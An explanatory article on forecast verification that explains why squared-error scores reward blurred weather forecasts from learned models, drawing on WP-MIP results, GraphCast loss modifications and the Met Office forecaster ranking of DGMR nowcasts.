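# Can forecast scores reward models that game them? Statistical metrics and expert judgement compared

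## How are forecasts scored, and what does it mean to game a score?

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what later happened, usually using a numerical score. Weather services use it to learn whether their forecasts are improving, what kinds of error they contain, and which of two forecasting systems is better. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) dates the study of verification back to at least 1884. Verification has become more important with machine-learning models because developers use such scores to train, tune and rank them.

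Gaming a score means raising it without improving the quality it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends to. Weather forecasting offers unusually clear evidence of this, because professional forecasters have ranked some of the same predictions as the scores, and the rankings do not always agree. *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) compared three learned models on a set of intense showers over eastern Scotland in June 2019. The models' scores were close, but their maps looked quite different, and 93% of the forecasters who judged the case, all from the Met Office (the UK's national weather service), ranked the same model first. This raises the question of which to trust when a score and experienced forecasters disagree.

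### Matching a forecast with the weather

A gridded rain forecast divides a map into square cells and gives each cell a number, such as a rain rate in millimetres per hour. Meteorologists call a detailed forecast for only the next few hours a nowcast. In the British study, each nowcast consisted of 18 maps at five-minute steps, with cells 1 km across and maps as large as 1,536 by 1,280 km. The largest maps had nearly two million cells, so a single forecast could contain about 35 million numbers. Nobody can check that many by eye, so they need to be summarised.

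Scoring a forecast also requires a map of the rain that fell. Weather radar covers whole regions, and software converts its echoes into estimated rain rates on a grid, so forecast and observation can be compared cell by cell. These estimates have gaps. *Increasing the accuracy and resolution of precipitation forecasts using deep generative models* (Price and Rasp, 2022) tested its system against American radar and kept only map patches where at least 90% of the pixels passed a quality threshold.

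Much of the world has no public radar record, so researchers there often score forecasts against an analysis, which is a best estimate of the whole atmosphere that a weather centre computes by blending observations with a forecast model. A reanalysis does the same for past decades. Most comparisons of global models use a reanalysis called ERA5. McGovern and colleagues point out that ERA5 has known biases, does not draw directly on radar for its rain, and often differs widely from rain gauges. Most global learned models also learned their rain from ERA5, so scoring them against it rewards them for reproducing its mistakes.

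The choice of which observations to treat as the truth can favour one forecast over another, even before anyone chooses a scoring formula. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes Jive, the system the Australian Bureau of Meteorology built to verify its forecasts. The Bureau's forecasters said they would trust the results more if they were based on weather stations, partly because the gridded rain analyses covered a different 24-hour period from the forecasts. Jive therefore mostly compares each station's observations with the forecast at the nearest grid point. It leaves out stations that don't represent their grid cell well, such as one on the edge of an exposed cliff.

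The forecasts themselves come from two quite different sorts of machinery. A physics-based model, also known as numerical weather prediction, starts from an estimate of the present atmosphere and solves equations to carry it forward. The result is one possible state of the atmosphere. It may be the wrong one, with the storm over the wrong valley, but it looks like weather. (For the first two hours such models do poorly, since a simulation needs time to settle. Conventional nowcasting systems therefore take the latest radar picture and push the rain along with the estimated wind.)

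A learned model need not contain any equations describing the atmosphere. Its developers feed it past radar maps or analyses, use a formula called a loss to turn the gap between output and outcome into one number, and adjust the model's parameters to make that number smaller. This procedure forces the output to look like weather only if the loss penalizes output that doesn't. Ravuri and colleagues argue that the standard scores rest on an unstated assumption that every forecast is physically plausible. That assumption was fairly safe when all forecasts came from simulations or displaced radar images.

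### The basic scores

Mean squared error (MSE) is the simplest of them. With $x_i$ for the forecast value, $y_i$ for the observed value and $N$ pairs of the two,

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between forecasts and observations, so lower is better. Its square root, RMSE, is in the same units as the forecast. *Forecast verification*, an online guide from the World Meteorological Organization working group JWGFVR, gives an example of ten daily temperature forecasts with an MSE of 10 and an RMSE of 3.2 °C. The largest error, 6 °C, contributes 36 of the 100 squared degrees in the sum. Squaring gives large errors much more weight, and the guide warns that this may encourage cautious forecasting.

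For rain, the practical matter is often whether it will exceed some amount. Pick a threshold, say 5 mm per hour, and every cell becomes a yes or a no. Suppose a forecast produces these counts:

| | Heavy rain observed | No heavy rain observed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain forecast | 20 hits | 30 false alarms |
| No heavy rain forecast | 10 misses | correct negatives (not used below) |

The critical success index (CSI) divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

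$$\text{CSI}=\frac{20}{20+10+30}=0.33$$

Frequency bias divides the number of times the event was forecast by the number of times it occurred:

$$\text{frequency bias}=\frac{20+30}{20+10}=1.67$$

A value above 1 means over-forecasting. Here the forecast had heavy rain five times for every three times it fell.

A second forecast for the same 30 events has 12 hits, 18 misses and 6 false alarms. Its CSI is 12/36, again 0.33, but its frequency bias is 0.6. The first forecast caught two thirds of the heavy rain but raised many false alarms, while the second caught 40% and raised few. A flood-warning office would not treat them as equals, even though their CSI is the same. Frequency bias is also inadequate on its own. Thirty forecasts of heavy rain, every one in the wrong cell, would have a perfect bias of 1 and a CSI of zero. Cell-by-cell matching also counts a storm forecast slightly off its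 true position as both a miss and a false alarm, which meteorologists call the double penalty.

The discussion so far treats a forecast as a single claim, but forecasters often prefer an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time that together express uncertainty. If three members out of ten bring rain to a town, the forecast chance of rain there is 30%. An ensemble system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that rain follows on about 30% of the occasions when it gave a 30% chance. Price and Rasp note that a forecaster can be well calibrated just by issuing the long-term average every day, which isn't very useful. A good probability forecast must also be sharp, meaning that it narrows the range of outcomes as far as it can while staying calibrated.

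The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) tests calibration and sharpness together by comparing the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. For every possible amount of rain, the ensemble implies a probability that the true amount will be no greater. The CRPS compares that probability with 1 if the true amount was no greater, and with 0 if it was. It then adds up the squared differences across all amounts, so a lower score is better. If half the members are dry and half give 10 mm, the CRPS is 2.5 mm whichever of the two happens. A single prediction of 5 mm would score 5 mm in both cases, because the CRPS of a single number is the size of its error.

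Real systems differ by much less than that. In Price and Rasp's comparison, an operational regional system had a CRPS of 0.562, their learned model 0.574, and a plain interpolation of a coarse global ensemble 0.605. The best and worst of these scores differ by about 7%, so a small undeserved gain could change the ranking.

Scoring a forecast also requires a clear definition of what the number stands for. For many years the Australian Bureau's hourly wind forecast had no exact definition. The automated system issued a median wind for the moment on the hour, while the human forecasters aimed nearer to the peak within the hour, which suited wind warnings better. When the two are scored against the same observations, the result depends heavily on which target those observations match. Loveday and colleagues report that the verification results exposed this inconsistency, and the Bureau split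 the forecast into two products. The scoring formula also has to fit the target. MSE is appropriate when the task is to forecast the mean, but not when it is to forecast a high percentile.

### Three kinds of goodness

In *What is a good forecast?*, Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three properties that people confuse when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between the forecast and the observations. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision makers get from using the forecast.

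The review *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) observes that nobody else can directly check consistency as Murphy defines it, because the judgement exists only in the forecaster's mind. Brooks and Doswell (1996) had to leave it out of their study of forecasts. A learned model has no private opinion behind its output, so it is unclear what consistency should mean there. McGovern and colleagues concede that it has no formal definition for models issuing a single forecast. They reinterpret it as steady behaviour over time, which a handful of case studies cannot establish.

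Forecast quality and value differ more often than one might expect. JWGFVR gives the example of a detailed model that correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. The forecast would do poorly on most standard scores, yet it could be very useful to the person writing the public forecast that day. A prediction of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has excellent quality but almost no value. Where missing an event has serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, deliberate over-forecasting may serve users well even though it worsens squared-error scores.

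Murphy added that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear, and may not even be monotonic if one ignores that quality has many facets. A forecast can therefore improve on one measure of quality while becoming less valuable.

MSE, CSI and CRPS measure a forecast's quality but not its value, and each captures only some of the nine attributes of quality listed in the JWGFVR guide, which include bias, accuracy, reliability and sharpness. Formulas for value need another input, such as the ratio of what it costs a user to take precautions to what the user would lose without them. That ratio varies between users, so the best forecast for an airport may not be the best for a farmer.

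### Three routes to an undeserved score

A person can game a score by hedging. Wilson and Ebert, two meteorologists who wrote a short guide to the subject, use Murphy's earlier definition, in which hedging occurs when a forecast differs from the forecaster's judgement. In their example, a forecaster believes the chance of an event is 50% but announces 20% in the hope of a better score. In everyday speech hedging means avoiding commitment, but someone who believes 50% and says 50% has not hedged in Murphy's sense, even if the caution also helps the score. Hedging requires intent because the forecaster has to state something other than what they believe. Statisticians have designed scores, known as proper scoring rules, to remove the motive for doing so.

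A model can also do well on a score because its developers trained it on that score or a similar one. If the loss and the test both use squared error, training favours whatever lowers the test error, including things no user would want. According to McGovern and colleagues, RMSE rewards learned models for producing smooth fields rather than physically realistic ones. Price and Rasp explicitly included an approximation of the fractions skill score, an established rain score, in the loss for the first stage of training and dropped it in the next.

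Training a model on something close to the score is legitimate and often improves the forecasts. Ravuri and colleagues first trained their generative model only to produce radar maps that a second network could not tell from real ones. The maps were then about as accurate as assuming that the rain stays where it is. Accuracy rose once they added a penalty on the cell-by-cell difference between the average of several forecasts and the observed rain. So a score-like term in the loss is not by itself evidence of gaming, which happens when the score keeps rising after the forecasts have stopped improving.

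A developer who tries twenty settings and keeps the best-scoring one is doing by hand roughly what training does automatically, and may end up with the same side effects. The choice of test cases can also favour a model. McGovern and colleagues complain that studies of learned weather models often test on a few hand-picked events or a single region. A developer may choose events in good faith, because they were famous or had good data, and still end up with ones that suit the model. McGovern and colleagues' benchmark fixes the list of events in advance and draws it from 2020 to 2024, years that developers often keep out of training.

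Forecasters' opinions can also be wrong. In the dry season of 2016, meteorologists in Australia's Northern Territory routinely adjusted the automated temperature forecasts. They had no access to verification results, so they didn't know their changes were making the forecasts worse. After seeing the results, they mostly left the automated temperatures alone, and in later seasons short-range accuracy improved by the equivalent of more than a day's lead time.

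Colleagues of these forecasters around the country kept adjusting the automated guidance for extreme heat because they were convinced they could improve on it. Ordinary MSE showed hardly any difference between the human and automated forecasts. Loveday and colleagues compared them over the "Black Summer" of 2019–2020 using a version of MSE that concentrates on temperatures above each station's 97th percentile. On that measure, the human forecasts were clearly better for the first three days ahead, with a gain of about one day's lead time.

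## Why does a blurred forecast score well?

Learned weather models tend to produce maps with softer fronts, weaker storms and less fine detail than real weather has. Meteorologists call this blurring or smoothing. It often improves a forecast's score, even when the score compares forecast and observation cell by cell. This happens because of the arithmetic of averages, which would apply equally to guessing house prices.

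### Squared error and the average

Take one cell of a rain map. Given what the forecaster knows, the rain there is an uncertain quantity $Y$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the forecast has to be a single number $x$. The error $Y-x$ equals $(Y-\mu)+(\mu-x)$. Square that, average over all the possible outcomes, and the cross term drops out because $Y-\mu$ averages zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-x)^2]=\sigma^2+(x-\mu)^2$$

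The forecaster cannot change $\sigma^2$. The second term is zero at $x=\mu$ and positive anywhere else, so expected squared error is smallest at the average of all outcomes still possible. Statisticians call this the conditional mean, because it depends on the information available. Few outcomes are possible five minutes ahead, so their average looks much like any one of them, but the average of the outcomes possible ten days ahead may look like none of them.

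The same argument applies separately to each cell of a map, so the best-scoring map has the mean for that cell in every cell. No term in the formula depends on whether neighbouring values make sense together.

Forecasting the median, rather than the mean, minimises the expected absolute error. Suppose the forecaster raises the forecast $x$ by a tiny amount. The error grows by that amount for every outcome below $x$ and shrinks by the same amount for every outcome above it. Raising $x$ therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above $x$, and lowering it does so as long as more than half lies below. Where the possible values spread evenly around the middle, as they often roughly do for temperature, the median and the mean nearly coincide, and training on either error gives a similar blur. For rain the two can differ, because the median is zero if the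 chance of rain in a cell is below 50%.

### One shower, five cells

Suppose a 10 mm/h shower will fall in exactly one of five neighbouring cells, each equally likely. One forecaster picks a cell and puts the whole shower there. Another forecasts the conditional mean, 2 mm/h in all five cells. A third forecasts no rain at all.

The sharp guess is right one time in five, with no error. The other four times it is 10 mm/h too low in the wet cell and 10 mm/h too high in a dry one, so the squared errors sum to 200, and the average over all five cases is 160. The blurred forecast is 8 mm/h too low in the wet cell and 2 mm/h too high in each of the four dry ones, so its squared errors sum to 64 + 16 = 80 every time. The table shows the expected errors, summed over the five cells, and the CSI after pooling the counts from many such showers.

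| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | CSI at 1 mm/h | CSI at 5 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm/h in one cell | 160 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 mm/h everywhere | 80 | 16 | 0.20 | 0 |
| No rain | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Over five typical showers, the sharp guess gets one hit, four misses and four false alarms, so its CSI is 1/9 at either threshold. At 1 mm/h, the blurred forecast hits every shower but also produces four false alarms each time, so its CSI is 1/5. At 5 mm/h, its CSI is zero because it never predicts rain that heavy.

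All three forecasters have the same information about the weather. Under squared error, the blur scores best, and even the dry forecast beats the one that tries to place the shower. Under absolute error, the dry forecast scores best because the median is zero in every cell. The blur scores well on CSI at the low threshold despite a frequency bias of 5. The forecaster who drew a realistic shower on the map scores best only on CSI at the high threshold, despite getting its position wrong four times out of five.

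### The price of realism

The ratio of 160 to 80 has nothing to do with the number of cells. Let $X$ be a random draw from the true distribution of possible outcomes, independent of what then happens. $X$ and $Y$ have the same mean and the same variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2]=\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Y)=2\sigma^2$$

The conditional mean has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. A realistic forecast, meaning one drawn at random from the distribution of possible futures, has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, so its RMSE is higher by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41%.

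A perfect physics-based simulation started from slightly imperfect observations eventually becomes such a draw. The developer of a learned model can therefore beat an excellent simulation on RMSE at long range simply by reducing the variation in the forecast. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, credit the $\sqrt{2}$ result to work by Leith in 1974 and complain that the literature on learned models has been confused about it.

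The measured penalty is close to what the formula gives. The mean of an ensemble of $M$ members is slightly noisy, which raises its squared error to $(1+1/M)\sigma^2$. With nine members, the RMSE of a single member should therefore be 1.34 times that of the ensemble mean. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) measured ratios of 1.33 to 1.35 for every field five days ahead with its main learned model. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), on another learned ensemble, acknowledges that its sharp individual members score worse at long range because limited predictability favours blurry forecasts.

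### The double penalty

In the shower example, misplacing the shower incurs a double penalty of 200, made up of 100 for the miss and 100 for the false alarm. Leaving the shower out incurs only the 100 for the miss. McGovern and colleagues point out that timing errors can also incur the double penalty, since a storm that arrives late is a false alarm at one hour and a miss at another.

How much a displacement costs depends on the size of the feature. Suppose the true field is a wave $A\cos(kx)$, and the forecast wave has the right height and length but a phase error $\varphi$, where 360° is a full wavelength. Each wave has a mean square of $A^2/2$, and the mean of their product is $\tfrac{1}{2}A^2\cos\varphi$. The mean squared difference is therefore

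$$\frac{A^2}{2}+\frac{A^2}{2}-A^2\cos\varphi=A^2(1-\cos\varphi)$$

A flat forecast with no wave costs $A^2/2$. The two are equal when $\cos\varphi=1/2$, which means a phase error of 60°, or a sixth of a wavelength. Beyond that, omission wins. (Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, give the same formula for the displaced wave, but place the switch at about half a wavelength. Their formula doesn't support that.)

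If a forecast misplaces a feature with a wavelength of 200 km by 50 km, a quarter of a wave, the error is $A^2$, twice the error from leaving the feature out. For a planetary wave 8,000 km long, the same displacement gives an error of less than a thousandth of $A^2$. Training on squared error therefore strongly favours including the planetary wave and does very little to favour including the small feature. The incentive to smooth gets stronger as grids get finer. Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*, describe the smoothing from MSE as significant in high-resolution modelling. Their model has a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic countries.

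Omitting the wave is usually not the best option either. If the wave is equally likely to be ahead of its expected position or behind it by the same phase $\varphi$, the average of the two possibilities is a weaker wave in the middle, with height $A\cos\varphi$. At 60°, this forecast has half the true height and an error of $0.375A^2$, compared with $0.5A^2$ for omitting the wave.

In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) derive the general rule that MSE is lowest when the forecast's amplitude at each spatial scale is $\rho$ times the true amplitude, where $\rho$ is the correlation between forecast and truth at that scale. If the correlation is 0.3, for example, the forecast with the lowest MSE has 30% of the true amplitude. They observed this while training a coarse version of GraphCast, a global learned model. At wavelengths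 near 400 km, the forecast's amplitude first collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned to predict that scale. The ratio of forecast to true amplitude stayed close to the correlation throughout.

Garg and colleagues state the result in terms of energy, meaning the amount of variation a field has at each scale. The energy missing from the conditional mean equals the variance that nobody could have predicted. Small features become unpredictable first, so the loss should begin there and spread to larger ones as the forecast runs on. In a test of ten learned models, the seven they class as MSE-trained lost energy in this way. Five days ahead the forecasts had less than half the real energy at wavelengths around 500 km, and by day 15 the same was true at around 1,300 km. The three models with other training losses kept their small-scale energy, and one of them had too much. (One of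 the seven, Pangu-Weather, actually learned from absolute error, but for the reason given above the two should behave alike for most large-scale fields.)

### The lowest error in WP-MIP

The clearest recent case of blurred forecasts topping a ranking comes from the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project, which the World Meteorological Organization supports. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) reports the project's first results. Eleven institutions, most of them national weather services, contributed physics-based models, learned models or hybrids of the two. The core experiment has 122 ten-day forecasts, one starting every three days throughout 2024. The organisers chose that year because many learned models had trained on data up to 2022.

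The learned models did very well on RMSE. At the 500 hPa level, which has about half of the atmosphere's mass below it, those that closely follow GraphCast's design had temperature errors similar to those of the best physics-based model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Beyond day 7, the China Meteorological Administration (CMA) learned model had the lowest RMSE.

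McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues then measured the energy in the upper-level winds on day 10. Every learned model had significantly too little energy in features shorter than about 2,000 km. The CMA model's deficit started near 8,000 km, a wavelength that spans much of an ocean basin. They attribute that model's low RMSE late in the forecast to the suppression of scales it could not predict, and note that the forecasts resembled an ensemble mean in both error and energy.

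By contrast, the German weather service's learned model kept the most energy over a broad range of scales, but its error grew faster than that of the other learned models. Its developers trained it only on three-hour forecasts. They also used a finer grid and more detailed training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training only on short forecasts, though McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues think it mattered most.

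The hybrids come closer to a controlled comparison. A hybrid runs a physics-based model but keeps adjusting features longer than 2,000 to 2,500 km towards a learned forecast, while the model's equations produce the smaller features. These hybrids had far more variation at scales of a few hundred kilometres than the learned forecasts that guided them, and their energy generally followed that of ordinary physics-based models. Their RMSE was 0.1 to 0.2 K worse than that of the learned forecasts. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute the difference to the double penalty on the restored detail. If they are right, choosing a model by RMSE alone would mean losing that detail for an improvement of at most 0.2 K.

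These are preliminary results from one year, and the published scores cover only one temperature level and one wind level. But *Learning to Advect* (2026) found a similar pattern in two other learned models, Baguan and FuXi, which lost variability in several fields after about day five. The paper notes that such a loss can produce a favourable RMSE.

### Why training on longer forecasts adds blur

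Most global learned models forecast in short steps. GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next step. Developers usually begin by training on a single step. Large-scale weather is highly predictable six hours ahead, so the conditional mean is still fairly sharp. But small errors accumulate as the model reuses its own output, making forecasts for later days less accurate.

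The usual remedy is to run the model for several steps during training and penalise its error at every step. The model learns to handle its own errors, but the training target also changes. The conditional mean 72 hours ahead is much smoother than the one six hours ahead, and the model has to reach it by repeating the same step. Subich and colleagues found that smoothing at longer lead times increased as they extended GraphCast's training from one step to twelve.

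*Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) documents the trade-off for FastNet, a model from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. The developers added six-hour steps one at a time, up to twelve. Up to about seven steps, long-range RMSE improved, but the fields became blurrier and the error at six hours got slightly worse. Beyond that, the blur grew much faster and RMSE stopped improving. The developers settled on seven steps, and they acknowledge that the blur benefits the RMSE.

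Brenowitz and colleagues tested how much of the learned models' success comes from blur. For each model, they took nine forecasts that started at 12-hour intervals but were valid for the same moment, and treated them as an ensemble. Averaging blurs every model's forecasts, so a model that had gained its lead through blur should lose it. GraphCast beat Pangu-Weather on single forecasts by a margin that grew with lead time, but when the nine-forecast averages were scored, the two were nearly tied with each other and with ECMWF's physics-based model. On CRPS, for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, Pangu-Weather was the best at many lead times.

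Brenowitz and colleagues go further and claim that any model with better single-forecast skill at long lead times gets it by artificially reducing variance, which seems too strong. *GraphCast* (2022) tests a similar claim by applying an optimal blur to forecasts from versions of the model trained over different numbers of steps. Versions trained over more steps gained less from the extra blur, so they had learned to blur. But they still had lower RMSE after every version had received its optimal blur, which means the longer training had also improved something else.

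Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, explain the skill differently. Training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the atmosphere. In their account, a learned model picks up the average effect of those motions on the large-scale flow without the rapid error growth they cause in a simulation. They trained twelve networks with the same design and the same MSE loss on a simple mathematical system with slow and fast variables. The networks trained only on the slow variables, at coarse time steps, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than the networks trained on the full data. The loss cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for all twelve. The effect also appears in Pangu-Weather, whose version with 24-hour steps stays skilful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version with one-hour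 steps.

So the learned models have some skill at predicting the large-scale flow, but blur also lowers their RMSE. The RMSE alone does not separate the two effects.

### Is blurring cheating?

There is a good case that a blurred forecast doesn't game the score. A model trained on MSE is trained to predict the conditional mean, so a blurred map is the correct output. On this view the sharp forecast is more misleading, because it shows detail that nobody can know.

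*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) provides the statistical basis for this defence. Gneiting argues that a single-number forecast only makes sense if the forecaster knows in advance either the scoring formula or the quantity to report, such as the mean or the median. He illustrates the danger with a simulated, highly volatile asset price. A statistician knows the process that generates the price and forecasts its true conditional mean each day. An optimist always forecasts 5 and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05, and neither knows anything about how the price changes from day to day. After 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist has the lowest relative error, which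 divides the miss by the forecast.

Gneiting then adds a forecaster who knows the process and also learns in advance which score will apply. This forecaster matches or beats the other three on every score by changing the forecast to suit the score. Given the same knowledge of the price, the best forecast is the mean under squared error and the median, which is lower here, under absolute error.

 The same knowledge of the price yields one best number under squared error and a lower one, the median, under absolute error.

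By this standard, a developer who says "this map shows the expected rain in each cell" and reports its MSE has done nothing wrong. The forecaster who spread 2 mm/h over five cells would not be hedging either, provided the map was labelled "mean". The problem arises when the same map is presented as a picture of Thursday's weather, or is ranked by RMSE above a simulation designed to produce such a picture. The map shows an average and the simulation shows a possible outcome, which gives the map an advantage of up to a factor of two in squared error. By Gneiting's argument, the blurred forecast is not dishonest, but using RMSE to compare it with the simulation is invalid.

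The mean is often a reasonable summary of a single number, but a map of cell-by-cell means may show a state that the atmosphere never takes. In the example, exactly one cell gets 10 mm/h and the others stay dry, so the mean map shows light rain in all five cells, which is known to be impossible. *Single Member Selection in Ensemble Forecasting* found the same problem in averaged maps of daily precipitation. Averaging removed the high rates that individual ensemble members predicted over the Pacific and put too much rain in dry areas such as California.

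Developers can also ask a different question. At each scale, if $a$ is the forecast amplitude, $b$ the true amplitude and $\rho$ the correlation between forecast and truth, the squared error is

$$(a-b)^2+2ab(1-\rho)$$

The first term penalises the wrong amplitude. The second penalises the wrong position, but it also shrinks when $a$ shrinks, which rewards blurring. Subich and colleagues replaced $ab$ in the second term with the larger of $a^2$ and $b^2$. Weakening the forecast then no longer reduces that term, and the best amplitude is the true one no matter how poor the correlation is.

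They then retrained GraphCast briefly with the new loss, and report that its effective resolution five days ahead improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The original model had lost a quarter of the real energy at 1,250 km, whereas the retrained one begins to show too much energy at about 160 km. The improvement is large, but because the two figures use different criteria, calling it eightfold would overstate what they measured.

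### Who needs the detail

Whether blur does harm depends on how people use the forecast. Suppose all five cells drain into one reservoir. Its operator cares about the total, and 2 mm/h in five cells adds up to the right amount. Now suppose each cell has its own storm drain, which overflows above 5 mm/h. One drain is certain to overflow, but the blurred map shows no overflow. The sharp guess does show one, though probably at the wrong drain. The drainage office needs to know that each drain has a 20% chance of overflowing, which neither map shows.

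A blurred hurricane forecast is also more useful to some people than to others. Subich and colleagues compared the original and retrained versions of GraphCast on Hurricane Ian in September 2022. Five days ahead, both put the storm within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the two versions had equivalent position errors, but the original's storms were too weak by an amount that grew with lead time. The blur preserves the air currents thousands of kilometres across that steer a hurricane, but not the hurricane's strongest winds, which occupy a much smaller area. The forecast therefore remains useful for deciding which stretch of coast to watch, but may badly mislead someone who has to judge how strong the winds will be. When compared with weather station observations, both versions produced realistic temperature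 extremes, and retraining improved only the wind extremes.

Subich and colleagues warn that smooth fields are less suitable for guiding a physics-based model or for blending with new observations. WP-MIP's hybrids have a mild form of this problem, with some energy missing near the scales where the learned forecast hands over to the equations. Statistical post-processing, however, can make good use of a smooth forecast. It corrects raw output against past observations and turns it into probabilities, so nobody has to read the blurred map as a picture of the weather. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) found that adding a learned forecast to a blend of two physics-based forecasts made the blend significantly more accurate.

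## What did Met Office forecasters see that the scores missed?

Duty meteorologists at the Met Office turn forecasts into guidance and warnings, so they are among the people who need the detail that blurring removes. In *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (2021), Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues asked 56 of them to rank nowcasts from rival methods and compared the rankings with the usual scores. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and some worked at the Met Office.

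### How DGMR makes a forecast

Their model, DGMR (deep generative model of rain), takes the last four radar maps, which cover 20 minutes, and a set of random numbers, and produces 18 maps covering the next 90 minutes. A new set of random numbers gives another version of those 90 minutes, so repeated runs make an ensemble. DeepMind's *Nowcasting the next hour of rain* (2021) likens the task to generating radar movies.

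Ravuri and colleagues trained DGMR on about 1.5 million British radar sequences from 2016 to 2018 and kept 2019 for testing. About 89% of the cells in British radar maps are dry, and fewer than 0.4% have more than 4 mm/h of rain, so the researchers overrepresented heavy rain in the training set.

DGMR trains its generator, the network that makes the maps, against two other networks called discriminators. The discriminators learn to tell real radar from generated radar, while the generator learns to produce maps that they can't distinguish from real ones. The spatial discriminator classifies single maps. Real rain has sharp edges and small intense cores, so a blurred map is easy to identify as generated. The temporal discriminator classifies sequences that begin with the four real maps, and detects rain that jumps about from one map to the next.

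A plausible storm over the wrong town could satisfy both discriminators, so the training also includes a penalty for being wrong about where the rain falls. For each example, the generator makes six forecasts. Writing $x_i^{(k)}$ for the rain that forecast $k$ gives in cell $i$, $y_i$ for the observed rain and $n$ for the number of cells in all 18 maps, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(y_i)\,\left|\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}x_i^{(k)}-y_i\right|$$

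The weight $w(y)$ is the observed rain rate plus one, capped at 24, so errors count more where it rained hard. (The printed formula has "max" where it should have "min".) Ravuri and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best CRPS on data held back from training.

The penalty applies to the average of the six forecasts, so each forecast can put a sharp shower in a different place while the average stays smooth. If the penalty applied to each forecast separately, training would push the generator to blur, as it does any model trained on cell-by-cell error.

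In the preprint, Ravuri and colleagues also test versions of the model trained without some of these parts. The version with the cell-by-cell penalty but no discriminators had the best CSI, but its CRPS was much worse and its power spectrum, which measures how much a map varies at each spatial scale, was poor. A developer choosing by CSI would have removed both discriminators. This is probably the cleanest evidence in the study that choosing by CSI can lead to the wrong model, because it compares versions of one network trained on the same data.

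### The rival methods

PySTEPS is a widely used, conventional open-source nowcasting system that moves the latest radar picture along. It makes an ensemble by adding random disturbances to the motion and intensity. Methods of this kind struggle when new storms form. Ravuri and colleagues gave PySTEPS a small advantage by giving it maps 512 km across, compared with 256 km for the learned models, because it did better with the larger maps.

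The UNet, a common design of image-processing network, produces a single forecast here rather than an ensemble. Ravuri and colleagues trained it on absolute error, with extra weight on heavy rain. The weighting has a large effect. In the earlier example of a 10 mm/h shower that will hit one of five cells, a forecast of no rain has the lowest average absolute error. Weighting each error by the observed rain rate plus one makes an error in the wet cell count 11 times as much as an error in a dry one. Each cell has a one in five chance of getting the shower, so each extra 1 mm/h in its forecast, up to 10 mm/h, reduces the average weighted error by 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 and adds only 0.8. The best forecast becomes 10 mm/h in all five cells. A weight like this stops a model from leaving out heavy rain, but leads it to forecast rain over too wide an area.

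The third rival was an axial attention model, which Ravuri and colleagues adapted from the earlier MetNet system to work from radar alone. It sorts rain rates into 32 bands and gives a probability for each band in each cell. To turn these probabilities into a map with one value per cell, Ravuri and colleagues chose the most likely value.

### The panel

The Met Office's chief meteorologist, who was independent of the research team and was not a judge, picked 141 days in 2019 with medium to heavy rain. A program then searched the radar maps from those days for the 256 km squares with the largest share of cells above 5 mm/h for medium rain or 10 mm/h for heavy rain. The resulting pool held 2,126 events.

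All 56 forecasters worked in guidance roles at the round-the-clock operational centre. After three practice rankings, each received a different set of 20 events, ten medium and ten heavy. The form showed the radar map at the start, the rain that radar observed after 30, 60 and 90 minutes, and forecasts for those times from DGMR, PySTEPS and the axial attention model. It did not name the methods, and their order was random. Forecasters were asked to rank the three forecasts by their opinion of "accuracy and value".

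Everyone then ranked the same three extra cases, which the chief meteorologist had picked because they were difficult. Ten randomly chosen forecasters later explained their rankings in recorded interviews that followed the same script.

DGMR came first in 89% of the medium-rain rankings (95% confidence interval 86% to 92%) and 90% of the heavy-rain rankings (87% to 92%), compared with the 33% expected by chance. The intervals are about as wide as they would be for 560 independent rankings. Each forecaster supplied ten of the 560, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger, but not by nearly enough to affect the result.

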